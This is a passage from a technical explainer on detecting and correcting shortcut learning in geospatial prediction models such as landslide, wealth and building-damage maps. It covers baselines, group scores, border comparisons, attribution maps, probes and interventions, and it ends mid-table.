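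The baseline predicted each test place v as a weighted average of the training labels y_t:

ŷ_v = Σ_t w_t y_t / Σ_t w_t, with w_t = exp(−D_t² / 2σ²)

Here D_t is the distance from v to training place t, and σ sets how quickly a label's influence fades with distance. Suppose σ is 50 km and there are two training places, one 50 km away with a label of 10 and the other 100 km away with a label of 20. Their weights are 0.61 and 0.14, so the prediction is 11.8. The researchers chose σ separately for each target and square size to give interpolation its best average score.

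The table shows how the image model did under a random split and how much of its R² it lost on the checkerboard.

| Target | R², random split | Loss on the checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 0.91 | At most 10% at any width |
| Night lights | 0.85 | At most 10% at any width |
| Population density | 0.72 | At most 10% at any width |
| Elevation | 0.68 | 49% at 16° |
| Road length | 0.53 | 33% at 4° |
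| House price | 0.52 | 35% at 4° |
| Income | 0.45 | 19% at 4° |

The image model clearly beat interpolation for five of the seven targets, so for these it had learned information from the images that location alone could not provide. The exceptions were elevation and, over short distances, house prices.

Interpolation reached an R² of 0.95 for elevation with half-degree squares. Elevation data do not depend on people filing reports, so uneven reporting cannot explain this result. Terrain varies smoothly enough for neighbouring values to predict it. For house prices, Rolf and colleagues suggest that much of the variation depends on factors that are not visible in satellite images, such as school districts and tax policies. Nearby sales reflect these factors, which would explain why interpolation did slightly better.

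Beating interpolation is weaker evidence that a model has learned the phenomenon itself when the images show features that affect what gets recorded. If a register lists only landslides that damaged buildings, a model that recognises buildings can predict its entries in every held-out square, including those far from any training label. The model would beat interpolation even though it had learned where people report damage rather than where landslides occur. A baseline that used only building density would be a better comparison.

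The result also depends on how strong the baseline is. *Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning for Implicit Earth Embeddings via Location Tying* (Hecht, Arzoumanidis and colleagues, 2026) compared a small neural network given raw coordinates with a network given the type of image features that Rolf and colleagues used. With 3,125 labelled places from around the world, coordinates reached an R² of 0.64 for elevation and 0.61 for population density, while the image features reached 0.41 and 0.47. With 1,024 places, the image features did better for elevation (0.34 against 0.23) but still worse for population density.

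These scores do not contradict the checkerboard results. Hecht and colleagues chose their test places at random, which helps a model that relies on location, and they had far fewer labels for training a model on 4,000 image features. A developer who wants to know what images contribute should therefore run the baseline on their own labels and split instead of relying on a published comparison.

*Global high-resolution estimates of the UN Human Development Index* also uses image features of this type to turn an official index into a detailed map. According to the paper, a filter taken from a picture of a city may indicate how urban another image is. Settlement type would be a more revealing baseline for such a map than coordinates.

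### Scores within groups

Scoring towns and the countryside separately, as Aiken and colleagues did in ten countries, removes whatever a model gains from telling the two apart.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for testing models outside their training conditions, includes subgroup performance in its official scoring. Its PovertyMap dataset has satellite images of 19,669 places in 23 African countries, labeled with DHS wealth indices. The model is trained on 13 or 14 countries and scored on others, and the test is repeated for five different choices of countries. Besides the overall correlation with the wealth index, the benchmark reports the lower of the urban and rural correlations, because earlier work had found that much of the performance came from distinguishing urban from rural areas.

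| Test places | Overall | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in the training data | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| New countries | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| The new countries, after training on places from all countries | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The overall correlation falls by 0.04 in new countries, but the rural correlation falls by 0.11. The last row comes from a model trained on the same number of places, drawn from all countries. Its rural correlation was 0.60, so the standard model did worse because it had not learned what distinguishes rural places in the new countries, not because those places are inherently harder to rank.

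Because wealth varies less within a group, some drop would occur without any shortcut, and a developer can calculate how much to expect. Suppose a model sees true wealth with the same amount of random noise everywhere. If V is the variance of wealth across all places and r the overall correlation, the noise variance N and the expected correlation in group g are

N = V(1/r² − 1) and r_g = √(V_g / (V_g + N))

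where V_g is the variance of wealth within the group. With r = 0.78, N is 0.64V. If each group has half the total variance, the expected correlation within each is √(0.5/1.14) = 0.66. Noise alone would produce the benchmark's 0.59 and 0.46 only if the variance were about 34% of the total in urban areas and 17% in rural ones. Anyone with the labels can check whether it is. Correlations below the expected values suggest that the model gets more of its skill from the contrast between groups than an evenly noisy one would.

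This calculation assumes equal noise, which is doubtful here. The DHS displaces rural locations farther than urban ones. The images are about 6.7 km wide, so a village whose published location is 5 km off does not appear in its image. That lowers the rural score even for a model that has learned the right features.

Later methods have improved the lower of the two scores only slightly. Crasto (2025), in *Robustness to Geographic Distribution Shift Using Location Encoders*, reports 0.45 for standard training and 0.51 for the best method tested. In that method, a second network learns from coordinates which kind of area a place belongs to and adjusts the wealth model accordingly. Adding the coordinates to the model's inputs gave 0.44. Several established methods for making models robust scored from 0.37 to 0.41, worse than standard training.

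The overall correlation was 0.78 for both standard training and the best method, so a developer looking only at that number would have seen no difference. Researchers still report pooled scores on the dataset. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.830 across ten new countries combined. This figure is not comparable with the 0.51 because it includes differences between urban and rural areas and differences in wealth between the ten countries.

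The lowest score also becomes less reliable as the number of groups grows. If a model's true correlation is 0.6 in each of ten districts, with 50 test places per district, the lowest of the ten measured correlations will average about 0.44 by chance alone. Good scores in every group also do not rule out a shortcut that works inside the groups. If rural records depend on distance to a road, a model can score well among rural places by ranking them by that distance.

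### Regressing errors on recording variables

Reference data allow a more direct check. For each place i with a reference value y_i, the developer calculates the model's error and regresses it on a variable z_i that describes the recording process, such as distance to the nearest road or office:

ŷ_i − y_i = a + b z_i + u_i

The slope b measures how the average error changes with z, and u_i is the remaining error. If the model underestimates events more at greater distances from the office, b is negative.

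A model trained on an administrative register also predicts the register's gaps, so its errors against the register don't reveal them. This remains a problem even when the administrative label is the only reference value available. In a linear regression, the gaps are hidden exactly on the training data, because least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with every input. A flexible model that fits well has approximately the same property, including in new places with the same recording process.

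The road example with steepness shows how badly this can go wrong. The recording variable in that example takes only two values, so b is the difference between the average error far from roads and the average error near them. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Inputs of the model | Errors measured against | Near roads | Far from roads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness and road distance | Register | 0 | 0 | 0 |
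| Steepness and road distance | True events | −2 | −9 | −7 |
| Steepness | Register | −3.5 | +3.5 | +7 |
| Steepness | True events | −5.5 | −5.5 | 0 |

When compared with the register, the model that relies on roads appears unbiased, while the model that ignores them appears to predict too few events near roads and too many far away. When compared with the true events, however, the second model is unbiased, and the first predicts too many events near roads and too few far away. A developer who used the register to "correct" the second model would therefore introduce the shortcut into it.

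For this check, surveying 200 randomly chosen places in each half of the region would be enough to detect a difference of 7 percentage points, since the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points. But if the surveyors reach remote places less reliably than those by the road, the reference data will have the same gap as the register.

Shrinkage toward the mean can also produce a slope without any recording effect. If it pulls all predictions 40% closer to the average and remote villages are one unit poorer than others, the model will overestimate their wealth by 0.4 relative to the rest. Fitting y_i = a + c ŷ_i + b z_i instead helps because c absorbs the shrinkage. If b is still clearly different from zero, remote and accessible places with the same prediction differ in their true values. This may mean that the model has learned a recording effect or that it lacked a relevant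 input.

Sometimes the explanatory variable comes from the labels. Algama and colleagues related the errors of their Sri Lankan model to how much each division's asset index differed from its neighbours'. They warn that both quantities depend on the index, which can create an association between them. For example, if the census made a division look poorer than it is, both its contrast with its neighbours and the model's apparent error would increase. They recommend checking the result against a measure that does not depend on the index.

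The same pattern of errors affects studies that use finished maps. *Satellite Data in Agricultural and Environmental Economics* (Wuepper, Oluoch and Hadi, 2025) describes an evaluation of a forest conservation programme in Mexico. Landowners' participation was correlated with terrain and cloud cover, which both affect whether satellites detect forest loss. The estimate of the programme's effect was biased before the evaluators corrected for this.

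### Comparisons at borders

Rock and rainfall rarely change exactly where one district ends and another begins, but the office that keeps the records does. A sudden change in the labels at such a line is therefore a reason to suspect the recording process. To measure it, a developer takes places within a few kilometres of the border and fits a separate line on each side:

q_i = a + J S_i + b d_i + c S_i d_i + u_i

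Here d_i is the distance to the border, counted as negative on one side, and S_i is 1 on the positive side and 0 on the other. J is the gap between the two lines at the border. The developer estimates J three times, using the label as q first, then the model's prediction, then an independent measurement of the intended signal.

| Labels | Predictions | Independent measurement | Likely explanation |
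|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Jump | No jump | The model has learned a difference in recording |
| Jump | No jump | No jump | The labels contain an artefact that the model does not reproduce at the border |
| Jump | Jump | Similar jump | The two sides really differ |
| Jump | No jump | Jump | The model has missed a real difference |

The independent measurement is necessary because policies can change the land itself. If one district allows logging on steep slopes and its neighbor forbids it, landslides may really be rarer on the neighbor's side of the border.

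Often there will be some of both. Suppose the register lists 0.60 landslides per square kilometre just west of a border and 0.20 just east of it, while laser scans find 0.72 and 0.60. The west-to-east ratio is 3.0 in the register and 1.2 in the scans. By the recording formula, the register's ratio equals the scans' ratio multiplied by the ratio of the recording rates, so the ratio of the recording rates is 2.5 (83% recorded in the west and 33% in the east). A model that predicts 0.50 in the west and 0.20 in the east has a ratio of 2.5, which exaggerates the real contrast, so it has evidently learned most of the difference in recording. This reasoning holds only if the scans miss the same share of landslides on both sides.

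This three-way comparison is a proposed test for trained models, not an established method, but parts of it appear in published work. In their preprint, Rolf and colleagues mapped the errors of their road-length model and found a sharp increase from Louisiana to Texas. They took this as a sign that the two states may use different methods for their road data. They had no independent measurement of the roads and measured errors only against the labels. Their check would therefore have missed the difference between the states if the model had fully learned it, because the predictions would have followed the labels across the border.

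Economists use borders to estimate the effects of policies. In one study that Wuepper and colleagues review, deforestation changed abruptly at Brazil's borders, but the slope of the land and the distances to towns, water and roads did not, so the researchers attributed the change to Brazil's forest policy. A global study of soil erosion likewise compared actual erosion with estimated natural erosion, which on average did not jump at international borders.

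In these studies, the third quantity describes the natural conditions, and if it does not jump at the border, that supports the conclusion that a policy caused the jump. A test for a shortcut in a model needs a third quantity that measures the intended signal itself. If the steepness of slopes did not jump at a border, for example, that would not show whether landslides become rarer there or are only reported less often.

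Satellite measurements can fill this role when the labels are official deforestation figures, which Wuepper and colleagues note can be too low where governments hide illegal clearing. But the errors in satellite forest maps vary with terrain, climate and cloud cover, so the measurement could also jump at a border that follows a mountain ridge. Borders that run straight across a plain are safer than those that follow ridges or rivers.

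A model can reproduce biases in how landslides are recorded even if its predictions do not jump at the border. Near the border, an image model with a two-kilometre window takes in land on both sides, which blurs any jump. If none of a model's inputs change at the border, it can spread the effect of one district's missing records over similar land in both. And if both offices record only landslides that cause damage, the labels will not jump, however many remote landslides are missing.

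## Inspecting what a model encodes and changing its inputs

A jump in predictions at a border can show that a model has learned a difference in how labels were recorded, but not which input carries that difference. To identify the input, developers can map which parts of an image or table influenced an output, test what information an embedding contains, or change one cue and run the model again. Changing one cue gives the strongest evidence because everything else stays the same.

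### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each pixel or input variable for its influence on one output. *Opening the Black-Box* (Höhl, Obadic et al., 2024) reviews the methods researchers use on satellite data. In the simplest, occlusion, the developer covers a small patch of the image with a neutral value, runs the model again and notes how much the output changes, then repeats the process for every patch. If covering a road lowers a landslide score from 0.8 to 0.3, and covering other areas hardly changes it, the map marks the road.

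Shapley values are a common way to measure how much each input contributes to the output of a model with tabular inputs. The calculation starts from the model's average output, reveals the inputs one at a time and measures how much each one changes the output. Because that change depends on the order in which the inputs are revealed, an input's Shapley value is its average change over all orders.

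In the first section's example, the model with both inputs predicts label rates of 12% for steep and 4% for flat ground near roads, and 1.5% and 0.5% far from them. The average is 4.5%. For a steep place near a road, there are two orders:

- Revealing the road first raises the prediction from 4.5% to 8%, and steepness then raises it to 12%. The road gets 3.5 points and steepness 4.
- Revealing steepness first raises the prediction to 6.75%, and the road then raises it to 12%. The road gets 5.25 points and steepness 2.25.

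On average, the road gets about 4.4 points and steepness 3.1, which together account for the 7.5 points between 4.5% and 12%.

In that example, roads had no effect on landslides, but people recorded more of them near roads. In another region, officials might record every landslide, but road cuts might make landslides eight times as frequent. If the true rates there were 12%, 4%, 1.5% and 0.5%, the register would look the same as before, and a developer would train the same model and get the same Shapley values. The 4.4 points measure how much the model uses the road, but they don't show whether the road indicates hazard or reporting. The maps of the naturalness networks leave a similar doubt about wetlands.

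Correlated inputs also make partial dependence plots less reliable. These plots show how the average prediction changes as a developer varies one input, and Höhl and colleagues note that the method assumes independent inputs. In mountains, altitude and distance to a road usually rise together, so the plot includes predictions for combinations that hardly occur, such as a road beside a high summit.

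### Maps that mark whatever stands out

Attribution maps for images have a more basic problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to identify the class. In the second, half of each had one, and in the third, none did.

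The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 on images with the same watermark arrangement as the training set, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. A useful attribution method should therefore have marked the watermark more strongly for these networks than for the other networks.

All five methods tested marked the watermark strongly for every network, including those trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance its area received, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the model.

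Roads in satellite images are often bright lines with sharp edges, so these methods may mark them even if the model ignores them. The experiment is a good reason not to treat a marked road as evidence of a shortcut, although it used photographs and did not test roads.

Attribution maps can also miss a shortcut. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that attribution methods may overlook a model's sensitivity to colour or scale and cannot highlight something that is absent. If a wealth model predicts poverty because an image contains no buildings, there is no object for the map to mark.

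### Grouping maps to find recurring shortcuts

A shortcut may affect only some images, and inspecting thousands of relevance maps by eye is impractical. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) proposed spectral relevance analysis, which groups the maps by similarity.

It starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward through a neural network from the output to the pixels. Each neuron's relevance R is divided among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions z_j:

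R_j = R × z_j / Σ z

If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and two others contribute 3 and 1 to it, those two receive 0.6 and 0.2. The final pixel scores add up to the network's output. The researchers then clustered the resulting maps by similarity and examined examples from each cluster.

The method showed that an older type of image classifier recognised horses in four ways. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other surroundings, and two on a source tag in the corner of upright or wide pictures. Nobody had noticed this tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset.

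The researchers confirmed the shortcut by editing images. Removing the tag considerably weakened the classifier's horse predictions, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. This evidence does not depend on the maps, which matters because Clark and colleagues found that the same propagation method highlights watermarks regardless of what a network has learned.

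Clustering also revealed a shortcut that the team had missed when inspecting the maps by hand. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the strips that software had added to make pictures square. Around aeroplanes, these strips were mostly plain blue. Changing how the software filled them strongly affected the network's output.

Delzer and Bender had less success when they tried to reproduce this kind of discovery. They used the method to sort images by a known spurious cue, in datasets where images that broke the usual pattern were rare. It worked almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. For four of the nine datasets, they could not obtain usable groups. In one of the other five, only 20% of the 30 images that the method placed in a rare group belonged there.

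Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers had to draw the groups by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have found the same groups. In one set of tissue images, the method picked out a black bar on a few images but missed the colour difference between images from different hospitals.

Administrative labels can pose the same difficulty. Recorded landslides far from roads are the most informative cases for finding out whether a model uses roads as a shortcut, but a damage register has few of them.

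Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, start from a suspected cue instead. They compare maps from three models:

- the model under examination;
- a reference model for the same task, trained on data in which the cue is about equally common in both classes;
- a model trained to recognise the cue itself.

For each image, they divide the maps into grid cells and rank the cells by importance. They then remove whatever the reference model's ranking can predict from the rankings of the examined model and the cue model, and correlate what remains. A high correlation means the examined model and the cue model weight the same areas, beyond what the task seems to require. Finally, they group images with similar patterns.

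In tests on faces, birds and three kinds of medical image, the groups helped locate errors. Achara and colleagues estimated each group's error rate from half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors. Masking the areas the method linked to the shortcut had weak and inconsistent effects on the gap between subgroups. The researchers call the masking tests inconclusive, partly because a masked image differs from anything in the training data.

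With a landslide register, this comparison would still not answer the central question of whether roads cause landslides or only lead to more reports. The reference model would learn from data in which roads are equally common among recorded landslides and other places, so roads would not help it predict the label in either case. A high correlation would again show only that the examined model uses roads.

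### Probing an embedding for location

A probe tests whether a model's embeddings contain specific information. The developer freezes the model and trains a simple second model to predict that information from the embeddings. If the second model predicts it accurately for held-out places, the embeddings contain it.

In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied this test to location. They chose 284 European solar farms because solar panels look much the same everywhere, which removes obvious clues such as crops or building styles. For each farm, they took embeddings from AlphaEarth and from two versions of Tessera, a model that summarises a year of radar and optical satellite data in 128 numbers. For comparison, they used raw values from the Sentinel-2 satellites, taken from either the farm's central pixel or a three-by-three-pixel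 patch.

They then trained ridge regressions to predict each farm's coordinates, keeping farms within 25 km of each other in the same test group. The last column weights the eight countries equally.

| Input | Mean error, km | Median error, km | Mean error with equal weight per country, km |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 180 | 145 | 333 |
| Tessera v1.1 | 236 | 175 | 614 |
| Tessera v1 | 257 | 178 | 676 |
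| Sentinel-2, patch | 381 | 290 | 807 |
| Sentinel-2, central pixel | 392 | 305 | 815 |

Random guessing within the range of the training farms' coordinates gave a mean error of 1,350 km. This comparison makes the probes look better than they are, because 231 of the farms (81%) are in Spain, and always guessing a point in central Spain would probably be far more accurate than a random guess. In a stricter test, the researchers reassigned the locations of groups of farms 999 times and repeated the whole procedure each time. The results were better with the real locations than with any of the reassigned ones, so the embeddings contain information about location.

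Accuracy fell when the researchers excluded training farms from a wider area around the test farms. It also varied widely across held-out countries. With AlphaEarth, the mean error was 157 to 189 km for the United Kingdom, depending on the type of probe, but 884 to 1,515 km for Romania, which had only two farms. Zhang and colleagues caution that the probes may have learned patterns specific to a country or the dataset, and they do not claim that the embeddings explicitly encode coordinates.

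An error of 180 km is small enough to tell many countries and large regions apart, but not neighbouring municipalities. A model built on these embeddings could therefore learn that one country's register is less complete than another's, even if its developer never supplied coordinates. Location may be recoverable more precisely where training places are closer together. In central Africa, Ploton and colleagues recovered coordinates to within about 25 km from satellite and environmental inputs.

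### What location encoders contain

A location encoder is a neural network, trained on images or climate data from around the world, that turns a latitude and longitude into an embedding. Location is available in the embedding because it is computed from coordinates, so it is more useful to test for what else the embedding contains.

In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) examined the encoders SatCLIP, GeoCLIP and Climplicit. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a list with only a few active entries. They could then look up the places where a given entry was most active and see what those places had in common.

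Some entries in Climplicit's list corresponded to a type of land in one region, such as rainforest in the Amazon basin or desert in Australia. Others mixed unrelated things from one region, such as farmland and desert in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. A model could use one of these mixed entries to identify the region and associate it with that region's recording habits. A few entries in the study responded to flaws in satellite images around Greenland.

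The lists preserved almost all of the information in SatCLIP and Climplicit embeddings but only about half to two thirds of the variation in GeoCLIP's. An explanation of GeoCLIP based on these lists could therefore miss much of what its embeddings encode.

The researchers also described the embeddings with words from a fixed vocabulary. Some encoders contained fine urban detail and others mainly climate and vegetation. Betti and colleagues give poverty mapping as a case where users cannot tell whether predictions rely on meaningful signs of poverty or on easier proxies such as infrastructure. Their method can show that infrastructure is present in an embedding, but not that a poverty model uses it.

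### From encoding to use

An embedding can contain information that a model's predictions don't depend on. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, where a₁ measures steepness and a₂ measures latitude. A probe can recover latitude perfectly from a₂. But if the landslide model is f = 0.9a₁, latitude has no effect on its predictions.

Delzer and Bender describe a method that comes closer to measuring use. The developer takes embeddings of places with and without a cue, fits a linear boundary between the two groups and finds the direction v perpendicular to it. The sensitivity of the model's output to the cue is then

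S = ∇f(a) · v

where ∇f(a) contains the rate at which the output changes with each number in the embedding. In the example, ∇f is (0.9, 0) and the direction for latitude is (0, 1), so S is zero. If the model were f = 0.9a₁ + 0.4a₂, S would be 0.4.

Cues are rarely this separate in real embeddings. Places near roads tend to lie on valley floors, so the direction for "near a road" would probably also reflect terrain. A model that uses only terrain could then appear sensitive to roads. Calculating the direction only from places with the same label reduces this mixing but may not eliminate it.

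### Moving buildings into new neighbourhoods

An intervention avoids this mixing if the developer can change the cue and nothing else. The building-damage study by Guo and colleagues is the clearest geospatial example covered here. Its nine models grade buildings from satellite images taken before and after a disaster.

Only 3.6% of the 53,850 buildings in the test set clearly differ from their neighbours, so a model that judges each building by its neighbourhood loses little in the overall score. Poor results on these buildings would not be enough to prove a shortcut, since an isolated damaged building might be harder to recognise.

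For each direction of the test, the researchers therefore sampled 500 buildings that matched their neighbours and pasted each one, with a four-pixel rim, onto open ground in another image. The new site had at least four buildings within about 30 metres, either all intact or all badly damaged. The pasted building covered none of these buildings, and its own pixels stayed the same in both the earlier and later images.

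The published results of this test cover seven of the nine models and exclude floods. The models classified 73 to 87% of intact buildings in a damaged neighbourhood as damaged, and recognised only 11 to 23% of damaged buildings moved into an intact one. When the researchers removed the building and left only the damaged surroundings, the models classified 56 to 89% of the empty sites as damaged.

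A separate model given only the building and a thin rim around it was almost unaffected by the move. It still missed 38 to 46% of real destroyed buildings that stood among intact ones, six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings in destroyed neighbourhoods. The shortcut therefore explains only part of the errors. Isolated damage is also rare in the training data and may look different, for example because less debris surrounds it.

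### Adding models that judge the building itself

Guo and colleagues then combined each existing model with two additional models, which they call experts. One receives only the building and its rim. The other also receives the surroundings, but in half of its training examples these come from another building in the same disaster. They also made buildings that differ from their neighbours appear five times as often in its training.

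For each damage level c, the method multiplies the probabilities that the K = 3 models assign to it and chooses the level with the highest product. This is the same as maximising

Σ_k log p_k(c | x)

Suppose there are only two damage levels, and the existing model gives a building an 80% chance of being damaged because its neighbours are. The building-only expert gives 10% and the other expert gives 40%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.032 for "damaged" and 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.108 for "intact", so the combined prediction is "intact".

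The table shows the ranges across models. The rows for moved buildings cover seven models, and the rows for real buildings cover all nine.

| Result | Existing models | With both experts | Building-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact building moved among damaged ones, called damaged | 73–87% | 27–44% | 4–5% |
| Damaged building moved among intact ones, still called damaged | 11–23% | 42–54% | 90–91% |
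| Real intact buildings among damaged ones, called intact | 57–78% | 68–80% | 84% |
| Real damaged buildings among intact ones, called damaged | 50–68% | 59–66% | 57% |

The experts greatly reduced the models' reliance on surroundings in the moving test, but the improvement on real buildings was smaller. Most of that improvement came from intact buildings that the models no longer called damaged. Three of the nine models became slightly worse at finding real isolated damage. Overall scores (macro-F1) still rose by 0.003 to 0.021.

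Combining any three models can improve a score, so the researchers also tried two ordinary classifiers in place of the experts. The overall score rose by about the same amount, but accuracy on buildings that differ from their neighbours hardly changed, so the experts' gain on those buildings came from their design. For floods, the researchers left the existing models unchanged because the experts had lowered the scores of five of the nine.

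The moving test resembles the second expert's training, so the results on real buildings are more convincing than the results on that test. Guo and colleagues tried an earlier remedy, which retrains a model on images in which a single damaged building has been inserted into an intact scene. The retrained model found 88% of such inserted buildings but was no better than before on real buildings that differed from their neighbours. Developers who train on an intervention therefore need a different test to find out whether the shortcut is gone.

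They also tested the experts on İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the 2023 earthquakes, which was not in any model's training data. The share of destroyed buildings recognised rose from 1 to 32% for one model, from 32 to 41% for another and from 31 to 42% for a third.

### What carries over to administrative labels

The labels in the building study came from annotators, so the study provides no evidence about label artefacts. Its test design can still show that a model relies on a cue, whatever the source of the model's labels.

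The result is harder to interpret with administrative labels. Pasting a building beside a ruin does not damage it, so the researchers knew the correct answer after the move. But nobody knows how much a slope's true landslide risk would change without a road, because cutting into the slope to build the road may have weakened it.

In the road example, changing the input for a steep place from "near a road" to "far from a road" lowers the prediction from 12% to 1.5%, a factor of eight. The factor is the same whether roads cause landslides or only affect reporting, so a developer needs reference data to separate the two effects. As in the border example, if laser scans found twice as many landslides on steep ground near roads as on otherwise similar ground far from them, a factor of two would reflect a real difference in landslides and the remaining factor of four would come from recording. This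 calculation assumes that the scans are equally complete in both places and that the model has learned the register's rates correctly.

### Tests for a road, a settlement and a border

The road test is easy to run on a landslide model that uses a table of inputs. The developer takes real slopes, changes only their distance to a road and compares the predictions. The new distance should also occur on similar slopes, to avoid impossible combinations. If the table contains related inputs, such as distance to buildings, these may still indicate that the place is accessible, so the developer should also try changing them along with the distance to a road.

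For an image model, the developer can replace the road with the vegetation beside it. The editing itself might change the prediction, so the developer should also take a second set of images and replace an equally large strip of vegetation with similar vegetation. If removing the road lowers the score by 0.30 and the control edit lowers it by 0.05, the difference of about 0.25 is due to the road. The developer can also add a road to an image of a remote slope to test whether the score rises.

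A settlement test for wealth maps could follow the building study more closely by keeping the centre of an image, with its roofs and streets, and replacing the outer part with a dense city or open countryside from the same country. A large change in predicted wealth would show that the model relies on the wider setting. Aiken and colleagues inferred such reliance from scores in ten countries but did not alter images.

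The change could be correct, because access to a city can make a village richer. To judge its size, the developer would need survey data on places with similar housing in different settings. Because the survey coordinates are displaced, the surveyed households may not be in the centre of the image, and their data may not match the part of the image that the developer kept. The test can still show what the model uses.

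An administrative border is not a landscape feature that can be erased, but if the model receives a district code or coordinates, the developer can change the code or move the point a few kilometres across the border while keeping the terrain inputs the same. A jump in the prediction shows that the model treats the districts differently. Determining whether that difference comes from how the districts record data requires an independent measurement on both sides of the border.

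If the model receives only an embedding a, the developer can change the part that distinguishes the districts. Let v be the direction that separates their embeddings, scaled to length 1, and z the average embedding of the neighbouring district. The altered embedding is

a′ = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

This replaces the place's value along v with the neighbour's average and keeps everything perpendicular to v. Delzer and Bender tested a similar projection as a way to correct models, but it can also be used as an intervention. The result is harder to interpret than that of moving a building, because v may contain real differences in soil or climate. Estimating v from places close to the border should reduce this problem, though the two districts may then be too similar to give a reliable direction.

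All of these tests require the developer to suspect a particular cue. Counterfactual generators search for cues by making small, realistic changes to an image that reverse the model's decision. In one of Delzer and Bender's examples, a generator changed a "not smiling" prediction to "smiling" by making a watermark bolder, and a person could see that the face had not changed. But if a generator reversed a landslide prediction by adding a track to a hillside, even an expert might not know whether the slope had become more dangerous or only more likely to appear in the register.

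## Correcting the labels, the model or the estimate

When a landslide model relies on distance to a road, the easiest remedy is to change the description of what the map shows, as was done for South Tyrol's intervention index. If users still need the original target, developers can change the labels, train the model differently, or keep the map and correct the figures they calculate from it. Each of these three options requires either information that the register lacks or an assumption in its place.

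### Leaving out poorly recorded areas

Italy's national landslide inventory combines twenty regional inventories compiled by different administrations. *Landslide susceptibility maps of Italy* (Loche, Alvioli and colleagues, 2022) used it to map eight types of landslide separately. The study divided the country into slope units and fitted a model for each type, with a separate intercept for every region. The intercepts suggested that some regions had recorded landslides more thoroughly than others. For each type, the researchers then removed the regions with poor records from the training data and predicted susceptibility in those regions with a model trained on the rest.

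The eight maps showed the same dominant pattern in the Alps and the Apennines. Mountains would stand out on almost any landslide map, so this agreement is weak evidence that the maps are accurate in the regions left out.

The random-intercept models for Austria kept poorly recorded areas in the training data and removed those areas' intercepts when making the map. Excluding the areas from training also prevents gaps in their records from distorting the other coefficients, but it assumes that terrain affects landslides there in the same way as elsewhere. It also requires a way to distinguish poor records from a real scarcity of landslides, which is difficult because either could produce a low intercept.

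In the road example from the first section, a developer could train only on the half of the region near roads. The model would learn label rates of 12% on steep ground and 4% on flat ground. Applied to the whole region, it would have an AUROC of 0.64 against the true events, compared with 0.57 for the model trained on both halves with road distance as an input. Its predicted rates would still be a fifth too low, because people recorded only 80% of the events near roads. If they had also missed most events in forests, the model would predict far too low a rate in forests across the whole region.

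### What a small random sample can settle

A more reliable remedy is to collect reference data at randomly chosen places. If the true event rate is p and surveyors check n places, the standard error of the measured rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the road example, p is 10%. A random sample of 400 places has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval would typically run from about 7 to 13%. The register covers all 20,000 places and gives a rate of 4.5%. It has no sampling error, but it is 5.5 points too low, and adding more places with the same recording habits would not reduce that error. A random sample of 30 places would have a standard error of about 5.5 points, so it would estimate the event rate about as well as the whole register.

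This calculation assumes that surveyors choose each place independently. To save travel, they might visit 40 villages and check ten slopes in each. If the outcomes within a village have a correlation of 0.1, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 and the standard error becomes 2.1 points. That would still be small enough to show that the register's rate is too low.

Rare events need a different sampling design, because at an event rate of 1%, 400 random places would contain only about four events. Surveyors can visit more of the places where they expect events, then weight each result by the inverse of that place's chance of selection. They must also visit some places where the model predicts no events, or they would never find the ones it misses.

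A few hundred places are usually too few to train a model to produce a detailed map, but developers can use them to check whether the register misses most events, choose between models or correct an estimate.

### Protecting the worst group

The building-only experts reduced a damage model's reliance on surroundings by limiting what part of the model could see. Worst-group training keeps the inputs and changes the training goal. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, so a model can do well overall while failing on a small group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest:

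min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g for its average loss in group g. Each group is one combination of a label and a known spurious cue. For example, in one dataset most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, so a model that classifies by the background makes few mistakes overall.

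At first the method helped little on two of the three tasks. Large neural networks can fit every training example almost perfectly, which leaves hardly any loss to reduce in any group. The method worked much better when the researchers stopped training early. The table compares this early-stopped version with ordinary training that continued until the network fitted the data.

| Task and spurious cue | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary | Worst-group accuracy, new method | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, new method |
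|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type, background | 60.0% | 86.0% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| Hair colour, gender | 41.1% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| Relation between two sentences, negation words | 65.7% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 81.4% |

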